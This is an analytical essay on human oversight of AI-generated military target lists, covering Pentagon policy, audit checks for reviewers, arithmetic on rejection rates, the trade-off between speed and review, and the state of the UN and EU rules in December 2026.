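The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. They added that a person who does not control the weapon by hand can still exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use it.

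Some flexibility makes sense, because a crew defending a ship from missiles can't deliberate as long as an officer who has a week to decide whether to bomb a house. A bigger problem is that the American wording only requires designers to *allow* judgement. Software that let B. spend an hour on each file would meet that requirement even if he were ordered to listen to a voice for 20 seconds. Article 36's phrase is more demanding because it requires somebody to exercise the control.

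Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" specifies a minimum review time. One lawyer could call 20 seconds "appropriate" for a list that the army has tested, and another could deny that it is "meaningful". They would be disagreeing about how good the test was or how many mistakes are acceptable, and neither term specifies either.

### What an inspector could check

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose more concrete requirements. They want the Pentagon to name a person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the software would keep logs and readable traces of its reasoning. Lawyers would also have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they do with new weapons. An inspector can easily check whether a name and a log exist, but would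 find it harder to check whether someone reviewed a target carefully. Several records would help with that.

| What to check | Record that would help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long each reviewer had each file open | An open file may go unread |
| Independent evidence | Share of approvals in which the reviewer used a source the software had not | Two reports may come from the same informer |
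| Power to refuse | What later happened to refused names, and to the people who refused them | There may be few refusals because nobody dares |
| Rejection rate | Rejections by reviewer, week and threshold | It doesn't show which names were wrong |
| Known error rate | Investigations of randomly chosen names before any attack | The result may come from another city or use a loose definition of a member |
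| Records for audit | The page as the reviewer saw it, the software version, the threshold and the approver's name | Reasons that a language model writes may not be the ones behind its output |

Average review times can be misleading. Suppose reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 90 names and five hours on each of another ten. The average is about 30 minutes, although nine out of ten people got almost no review. An inspector therefore needs the review time and file size for each case.

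A reviewer's power to refuse a target means little if a superior can give the name to someone else. If each reviewer independently rejects 60 per cent of wrong names, a single review lets through 40 per cent of wrong names. That rises to 78 per cent if a superior resubmits each rejected name until it is approved or three reviewers have rejected it. An army could prevent this by reopening a refused case only when there is new evidence, and by showing the next reviewer why the first one refused. It is harder to tell whether refusing damages a reviewer's career, because one who loses her post after many refusals may have been punished for them or may have been rejecting valid targets.

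Audit records take far less work than extra reviews because software can save most of them automatically. At Minab, they could show whether the school's record carried a warning, who opened that record, and whether Maven's ranking put the school on the first day's list. Somebody still has to read them, and the experts' December 2025 draft would leave the armed forces or their own government in charge of the inquiry, because it would have states maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations.

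An army could do well on every check in the table and still attack clerks, because none of the checks tests the army's definition of a member. Lawyers should test that definition, ideally before anyone trains the software.

### Reading a rejection rate

Critics of AI targeting sometimes treat a low rejection rate as proof of blind approval, while defenders may cite it as proof that the advice is good. In an invented example, two units each review 1,000 names and reject 20.

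| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names on the list | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong names rejected | 16 | 6 |
| Good names rejected | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong names approved | 4 | 294 |

Unit A has accurate software and careful reviewers. Unit B has poor software and reviewers who reject names at random. Both reject 2 per cent of names, so an inspector can't tell from the rejection rate alone which unit he is looking at.

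The rejection rate is more useful alongside an estimate of the list's error rate. If 10 per cent of a list is wrong and reviewers reject only 2 per cent, they approve at least 80 wrong names for every 1,000 on the list, even if every rejection is correct. The army's own sample check suggested that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were mistakes. If that estimate was right, any review that rejected a smaller share must have approved some of those mistakes.

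An inspector can also check whether reviewers reject more names when the list contains more errors. In the invented city, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises the share of wrong names from 11 to 45 per cent. Careful reviewers with enough evidence should then reject many more names. If they still reject only 3 per cent, the review isn't working, and the inspector can tell this without knowing which names are wrong. A rise in rejections would be weaker evidence that the review works, because the reviewers may have become warier of everyone.

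### Does a human check make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mainly for civilian government, and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight such policies assign to them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations often don't help. The policies then make flawed software look legitimate. Officials can adopt a tool the public would not accept on its own, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and they can blame that person for the mistakes she misses.

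Rosen and Anderson-Samways's demand for a careful review at each stage could become a rule of this kind. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If there were four stages and each review took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours to review, or 33 hours each for a team of 20. The team couldn't finish in a day, but the Pentagon could still announce that a person reviews every target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also ask for testing, training and more reliable software, so they don't rely on the reviewer alone. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

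Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one for this kind of decision is appropriate at all. The institution would also need evidence that its staff can do the oversight it plans to rely on, and the public would have to review and approve its case through a democratic process.

For a target list, the evidence could come from a trial that hides false files among the real ones. If reviewers with three minutes per name caught only 20 per cent of the mistakes, the army couldn't cite their review as a reason to tolerate a list that is 10 per cent wrong. It would have to give them more time or better evidence, set a stricter threshold, or stop using the software.

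People can sometimes oversee an algorithm. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they could check. But both groups had something to check the advice against, and Green's proposal would require an army to prove that its reviewers do too.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because an army that published its full test results might teach its enemies how to get a low score. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general would probably have to review the results in private, which is weaker than public approval. If the software failed the test, the army would go back to analysts working by hand, whose error rate may be just as unknown. Unless the analysts took the same test, the army could replace a mediocre tool with something worse.

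### When a careful check takes too long

Many officers would answer that slow review can also lead to deaths. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles, of which 90 are rocket launchers and ten are lorries with three civilians in each. If the army attacks all of them at once, it kills 30 civilians. A 20-minute check would find eight of the ten mistakes, so only six civilians would die. But if half the launchers drive away during the check and each later kills one person, the total rises to 51.

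Armies also worry about losing a war to an enemy with fewer scruples. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official telling the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the ...". Sometimes a last-minute check isn't possible. Semafor adds that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to pick their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators.

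The usual reply is that people can exercise control earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the UN experts' 2025 consultations included an open question about whether human control could be more indirect in some situations, for instance before a system selects its target.

Testing the software before the battle might work well in the rocket-launcher example. Suppose the army does this and chooses a stricter threshold, which flags 80 launchers and three lorries. If it attacks at once, it kills nine civilians, and the ten launchers that the software misses kill ten people. The total is 19 deaths, fewer than with either the immediate attack on the longer list or the 20-minute check. The numbers are invented and the result depends on them, but the example shows that an army can be careful without delaying its attack.

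Earlier control can include limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that an autonomous weapon may carry out, all of which the experts' December 2025 draft mentions. Armies can start exercising control when they buy a system. At this stage, according to UNODA's notice for an event on procurement, buyers carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats realistic testing, and proof that a weapon is predictable and reliable, as essential to meaningful human control.

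The ICRC also wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and never against people. The function of other objects can change, as when a civilian bus carries troops one day and civilians the next. Applying this principle to target lists would rule out everyone Lavender marked. It might not have saved the school at Minab, because the database described the site as a military facility.

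Control at an earlier stage can't replace every later check. The Patriot's makers and commanders could have narrowed its broad classification rules before the invasion of Iraq, which might have saved the Tornado. But nobody could have known that far ahead that a family would move into a particular house on the night of a strike. If a strike is likely to hit people who have just arrived, someone has to check the target again shortly before the attack.

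The argument from speed is also much weaker for targets that are less urgent than a rocket launcher, such as the suspected junior militants on Lavender's list. An army that wants to skip the check for a whole class of targets should be able to show what it would lose by waiting to check them. Even then, it may have to accept that an enemy who tolerates more mistakes will sometimes act faster.

### What the rules required in December 2026

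The law of war already requires feasible checks before an attack, whatever software an army uses. Few other rules deal with human review of recommended targets.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon, which can change it | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | Within the Pentagon, which can change it | Yes, mainly by promoting it |
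| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
| British policy on human involvement (2022) | As government policy, not as law | Its main pledge concerns autonomous weapons |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for civilian systems | Not if the use is exclusively military |
| UN experts' report (September 2026) | No | No |

Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action, and they want the Pentagon to add it. At present, the directive can apply to a missile fired at a school but not to the target list that included the school. They also mention a defence law for the 2026 financial year, under which a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could improve testing, but because it assesses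 models, it may not address how long reviewers have to check each name.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026. It calls for an "AI-first" force, and one of its leading projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Under the strategy, the department must treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which doesn't quite do what its users intend. Staff must follow the strategy as an instruction from the secretary, but it sets goals for adopting AI and no minimum standard for checking a target.

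The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy addresses the reviewer's problem more directly. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agreed that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is only a political commitment and created no body to monitor compliance.

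Britain said in a 2022 policy paper that it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This is a policy, not a statute, so a government can change it without new legislation. Semafor reported in June 2026 that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

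The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed provision on oversight. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law may exempt the police. These duties are binding but had not yet taken effect in December 2026. The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't require an army to have anyone confirm a target.

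### Automation bias in the UN talks

The UN experts were negotiating the only text that mentioned automation bias and might become a treaty. Under their December 2025 draft, states "should" take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They should also test their systems realistically, train operators and provide interfaces that people can understand. The draft presents the measure on automation bias as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from an international coalition of campaign groups, asked for those words to be deleted because the coalition wanted a legally binding text.

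The draft covers a weapon only if it can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". It therefore doesn't cover software that sends a name to an approver, even if the approver spends only one second on it. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the definition depended on what a system can do, not on its purpose. By that reading, a Patriot battery with an automatic mode would apparently count as an autonomous weapon, perhaps even while its crew operated it manually, but a scoring program that cannot fire would not.

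The final session, from 31 August to 4 September, weakened other parts of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. It also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Less than two weeks earlier, the ICRC had called some of these four essential to meaningful control. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others.

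The measure on automation bias may have survived. Another United Nations transcript shows that a delegation still supported it during the session, and Human Rights Watch doesn't mention it among the deletions. But the Human Rights Watch summary isn't a full comparison of the drafts, so the omission is only weak evidence.

The delegates also disagreed about what they had accepted. France reminded the others that the text "is not a treaty", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the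 High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of that meeting, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a treaty.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November, after negotiating all night, states at the convention's review conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

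Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In the meantime, existing law applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), but they have no dedicated protocol.

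A binding protocol that used the current definition would still not cover most of the software that recommends targets. An army could stay outside the protocol by having someone like B. approve each name. To cover his case, states would have to extend the definition to software that recommends targets, or negotiate separate rules on how a person must check its recommendations.
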